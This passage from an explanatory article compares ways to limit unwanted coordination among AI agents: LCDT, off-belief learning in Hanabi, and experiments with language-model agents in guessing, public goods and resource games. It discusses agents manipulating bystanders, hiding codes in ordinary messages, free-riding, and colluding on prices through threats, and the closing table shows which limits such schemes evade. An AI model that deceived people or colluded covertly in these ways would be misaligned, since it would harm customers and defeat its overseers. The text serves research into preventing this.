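An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking makes no difference. If its reward depends on a person's approval, it is indifferent between all its actions. One commenter on the post noted that the agent might do well if a sensor supplied the reward instead, and that it would then have less reason to manipulate bystanders.

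Shimi and Hubinger therefore saw LCDT mainly as a way to build simulators. The agent would predict a trusted adviser's answer and earn its reward for matching it, which doesn't require influencing anyone. In their proposal, the adviser is an imaginary person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies.

The protection also depends on the diagram labelling every agent correctly. If the diagram represented a person as a collection of mechanical parts, none of them labelled as an agent, LCDT would cut no causal links and the AI could again benefit from deception. In a pricing example, a seller whose diagram labels only its rival as an agent ignores the risk of a price war and undercuts the rival. If the diagram labels customers as agents too, the seller assumes that its price has no effect on sales and charges as much as it is allowed to. If the rival is a simple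 program that the diagram doesn't label as an agent, the seller takes the rival's retaliation into account.

A commenter on the post raised a further problem, imagining an agent that burns a kite while a person is flying it. The agent must assume that the person's choices are unaffected by what it does, so it expects the kite to be gone and the person to keep steering it. Hubinger accepted the contradiction but thought it would do little harm in a simulator, because it arises only at the moment of decision and the agent learns about the world separately.

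The commenter also described an agent that swaps the wiring of two buttons, which changes what each button does but not which one a person will press. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so an observer could notice it.

Indifference to other agents can also cause damage. An LCDT agent might delete itself to free disk space because it assumes that its future self will act as before. Hubinger answered that LCDT aims only to prevent hidden faults, and that developers would see this one in training. He took more seriously the worry that a simulation of a person might contain parts that count as agents. The LCDT agent could then not judge how adjusting those parts would change the result.

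Long tasks are difficult for a similar reason, because LCDT also treats the agent's own later decisions as another agent's. An agent that assumes it will do nothing after the current step never begins a job that takes several steps, but one that assumes it will carry on can begin a long-term plan, such as building a factory, which is the kind of plan LCDT was partly meant to prevent.

The post tests LCDT only on diagrams. A later method, MONA, applies a related idea in training. Filan (2025), who interviewed Google DeepMind researcher David Lindner about it, explains that MONA trains an agent to choose each action by whether a person considers it generally good, without optimising for later results. MONA therefore relies on human approval, which an LCDT agent would be indifferent to.

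### Reading nothing into a partner's moves

In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team scores a point for every card it plays in the right order, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the partner's cards that match. Playing three wrong cards reduces the score to zero.

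Agents trained by self-play often give hints private meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair in which the hint "blue" means the partner should play the leftmost card. An agent from a different training run would not understand that hint.

To prevent such codes, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, trained agents to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen them. Let τⁱ be everything player i has seen and done, and τ a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The player's belief is

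B(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ | τⁱ, π₀),

the probability of each complete history if everyone had followed π₀ up to now.

Suppose that, at the start of a game, a player learns from a hint that one of its cards is green. Only 1s are playable at this point. The deck has ten green cards, three of them 1s, so if the player can see no other green cards, the chance that this one is playable is 30%. The hint may reveal more, depending on why the partner gave it. If the partner gives this hint with probability h when the card is playable and k when it is not, the chance becomes

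0.3h / (0.3h + 0.7k).

If the convention is to hint only at playable cards, k is 0 and the chance is 100%. With h = 0.6 and k = 0.1, it is 72%. If π₀ picks moves at random, h equals k, so the player learns only that the card is green and the chance remains 30%.

The agent makes this assumption only about past moves. It expects everyone to play well from now on, so it still has a reason to give informative hints. Hu and colleagues show why this matters with a small game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing any points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game and collect 1 point.

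Hu and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and paired them up. Agents trained by self-play used the light as a code, but about half of the pairs had opposite codes and lost 10 points. Agents trained to respond to a partner whose past and future moves are all random ended the game. Off-belief agents gave up points to show Bob the animal and earned 5 points every time.

To stop the agents from developing conventions, Hu and colleagues changed the results from which the agents learn. They point out that withholding information would not have been enough, since agents given only the literal beliefs as input would still develop conventions. At each step of training, a separate model predicts what cards the player might hold if past moves had been random. The training program then calculates what would follow from the player's move if the player held those cards, and the agent learns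 from that outcome. Because the prediction doesn't take any convention into account, using one brings no benefit.

Hu and colleagues also proved that, for a given π₀ and amount of randomness in the agent's choices, this procedure has only one solution. Separately trained agents should therefore end up playing alike.

### Restoring the ability in steps

Designers can restore some reasoning about the partner by repeating the procedure. The first round of training starts from a random π₀ and produces a level-1 agent. That agent's policy then serves as π₀ for level 2, and so on. A level-2 agent assumes its partner has been choosing moves sensibly and sharing useful facts. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers the partner probably knows a reason not to make it.

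The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Rank Bot and Colour Bot give different kinds of hint, and Clone Bot imitates human players.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With an agent from another training run | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, an earlier self-play method | 24.0 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
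| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 15.6 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 16.8 |

Level-1 agents scored about three points less with copies of themselves than agents that had learned conventions, but their score barely dropped when they played with a separately trained partner. They knew the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. The SAD agents used a different network design, so their scores are not directly comparable. Other-Play prevents only some arbitrary conventions, and its score with Rank Bot is misleadingly high because Rank Bot is itself an Other-Play agent.

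Level 2 restored most of the benefit of reasoning about the partner. Higher levels helped with Colour Bot and slightly with Clone Bot, but scores with Rank Bot fell. An agent that reads more into a partner's moves does better only if the partner means what the agent assumes. In the cat and dog game, small training errors also grew at higher levels, and separately trained agents began to differ again.

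The results cover only games in which players take turns and share one score. If players choose at the same time among equally good options, as in the naming game, the procedure could settle on any of them unless the designers impose an order of play. Hu and colleagues left games with conflicting interests to future work.

### Asking language models to consider others

Off-belief learning stops an agent from making an inference by changing how it learns. With a language model, changing the instructions is much easier. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether telling agents to think about one another changes how they coordinate.

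In the task, each of ten agents guesses a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see each other's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The usual strategy of guessing the midpoint of the remaining range fails if everyone uses it. If the target is 137, ten identical agents guess 25, 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14 in turn, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150, 130 and 140. The last is as close as they can get. They can reach 137 only if their guesses differ, for example if seven guess 14 and three guess 13.

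Riedl compared three sets of instructions, each given to 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The plain version explained the game and recommended the midpoint strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer. The third kept the personas and told the agents to consider what others might guess, what roles they might be playing, and how to complement them.

To measure coordination, Riedl used mutual information, which can be divided into parts. For the current guesses X₁ and X₂ of two agents, and the pair's next guesses T,

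I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S.

U₁ and U₂ are what only the first agent and only the second agent reveal about T, R is what either would reveal, and S, the synergy, is what only the two together reveal. In the earlier example of a bit split between two agents, all the information is synergy, because neither agent's bit reveals anything without the other's. Riedl also measured how much three agents' current guesses reveal about the group's next error.

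The instruction to consider others clearly affected the second measure. Three agents' guesses gave essentially no information about the next error in the first two conditions, but significantly more than none in the third. The groups had become more predictable, mostly because pairs of agents were aligned. Adding a third agent gave little more information than the best pair did.

Whether groups showed synergy depended on the test. In the main test, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of instructed groups showed significant synergy. Riedl also sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and compared the groups with independent agents using the midpoint strategy. In that test, only the instructed groups showed synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the experiment as an example of how to test for emergence,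 but the conflicting results suggest caution about relying on any single test.

The GPT-4.1 groups were about equally successful under all three sets of instructions. Riedl also tested four other models, with 100 groups for each model and set of instructions.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and instruction to consider others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
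| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Both of the last two columns include personas, so comparing them shows the effect of the instruction alone. With the instruction, the success rate was slightly higher in one model and lower in three, though most of these differences could be due to chance. The smallest model's fall from 14% to 5.5% is only just large enough to suggest a real effect. Riedl attributes that model's poor results to its weaker theory of mind. But the model is also weaker in other ways, so its results do not show what removing theory of mind alone would do.

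Too much reasoning about others caused a different problem for Qwen3, a reasoning model that writes out long chains of thought before answering. Its agents often got stuck in loops while trying to reconcile the midpoint strategy with what others might be doing. Some escaped by deciding to treat the others' guesses as constant, rather like an LCDT agent. Riedl made the runs more reliable by instructing agents to repeat their last guess if they had re-evaluated it more than once.

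The experiment shows that an instruction can change how a group coordinates. But agents given the plain instructions could still think about the others, so the experiment does not show what the group would do without that ability.

### Reasoning models and public goods

If reasoning makes agents better at pursuing their own interests, it could also make them less cooperative. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pool, as in Stewart and Plotkin's study. Seven agents running on the same model played for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and contributed an amount c. If all seven joined the same group, an agent's payoff was

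20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions)/7.

Each contributed token produced 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only about 0.23 to its giver. If everyone contributed everything, each got 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

Agents also chose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, members could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. They received a second allowance of 20 tokens for this, which raised each agent's total to 52 if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. The agents could not talk, and the researchers changed their labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

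| Model | Average contribution | Decisions to contribute 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
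| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

All four conventional models contributed more than any reasoning model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. In their written explanations, agents whose contributions declined over time cited game theory and the benefits of free-riding more often, while cooperative agents referred more to the good of the group. However, this comparison relies on GPT-4o's classification of the explanations, and an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice.

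The comparison between models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training data and how their developers adjusted their behaviour. The three versions of o3-mini offer a better test, since only the amount of reasoning changes. Their average contribution rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, contrary to what the general conclusion suggests. But payoffs fell, perhaps because the agents punished each other more. With high effort, the agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or imposed sanctions. However, the figures for high effort and for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the other models had five.

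These experiments ran in early 2025, and later models may behave differently. The game has the same structure as price fixing, with undercutting as the equivalent of free-riding. If the general pattern holds, using models that reason less in order to prevent collusion might instead leave customers worse off. The pricing results of Fish and colleagues are consistent with this. The newer GPT-5.2 earned less from high prices than GPT-4 did, but the two models also differ in much besides reasoning.

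### Competing for a limited resource

Agents sometimes need to avoid making the same choice, as when several electric cars look for a free charging point. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tests how seven agents share a resource that can serve only C of them at once, with C from 1 to 6. In each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If more than C agents try, the system is overloaded, and the agents that held back gain a point and the others lose one. Otherwise, those that tried gain a point and the rest lose one.

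The agents used six small language models with between 124 million and 410 million parameters, one of them twice. Each model received the numbers of agents that had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. From this prediction, Johnson's program calculated x, the probability that demand would stay within capacity. An agent then tried to use the resource with probability

px + (1 − p)(1 − x),

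where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. If x is 0.8, the first tries 80% of the time and the second 20%.

Johnson compared five kinds of group. In the simplest, agents had no forecasts or learning and tried with a fixed probability of C/7. The other four were groups with identical models and learning, different models without learning, different models with learning, and different models with learning whose agents also formed groups with others of similar disposition. Learning meant adjusting p after wins and losses, while the language models themselves stayed the same.

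When the resource was scarce, the simplest agents caused the least overload. Identical agents that learned caused the most, because they could all move together. Agents that learned but ran on different models also caused a lot, though less when they formed groups. When there was room for only one agent, the group-forming agents overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds. For the simplest agents, the figure works out at about 26%.

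The ranking changed when the resource was plentiful. At a capacity of 5, the simplest agents would overload the system in about 36% of rounds, while using different models with learning brought overload close to zero. Adding group formation then made the result slightly worse. The ranking changed at a capacity of roughly half the number of agents, and Johnson found the same threshold with 11 and 15 agents.

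The threshold probably comes more from the design than from the agents' intelligence. Johnson spaced the initial dispositions evenly between 0 and 1, so for every agent that followed the forecast, another did the opposite. If all seven forecasts were equal, an average of 3.5 agents would try, whatever the forecast or capacity. That average is above a capacity of 2 but well below a capacity of 5. Johnson reports that the average did stay at about three or four in the group-forming version.

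The success of the simplest agents also depended on the designer, who set their probability of trying in advance to match the capacity, which the other agents never learned. A designer who knows the capacity can therefore give agents a good rule that requires no forecasting, but the experiment does not show that less capable agents would do better if they had to find a rule themselves.

Johnson emphasises that some individuals profited while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, followers in the group-forming version won 84% of the time. Since the system was overloaded in more than 90% of rounds, most of these wins must have come from holding back, and the agents seldom got to use the resource.

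Johnson cites a separate test by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than smaller ones in the same game. This makes it less likely that the failures under scarcity happened only because the models were small.

### Threats, codes and shared habits

Hanabi scores, correct guesses, contributions and overload all measure coordination that people want. The effect of these limits on unwanted coordination has to be inferred, and it depends on how the agents coordinate.

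| How agents coordinate | Under LCDT | Under level-1 off-belief learning |
|---|---|---|
| They threaten to punish a price cut | The threat fails if the diagram labels the rival as an agent | The threat probably still works, because past prices are public |
| They hide a code in ordinary messages | The sender sees no benefit in using a code | The receiver takes messages literally |
| They share a default choice | No change | No change |

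Off-belief learning does little against threats because it only changes what an agent infers about hidden facts, and an agent can see a rival's past prices without inferring them. LCDT works against both threats and codes, but an agent that assumes nobody will respond to it is unsuited to negotiation, customer service and most other work with people. Neither limit stops copies of a model from choosing the same letter or the same high price out of a shared habit.

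Off-belief learning could even help some agents collude. It makes separately trained agents play almost identically, which helps in Hanabi but removes the differences that Drexler wanted as a defence against collusion. Agents from different companies, if all trained this way, could find it easier to act together, particularly at the higher levels of off-belief learning, where they again draw conclusions from one another's moves.
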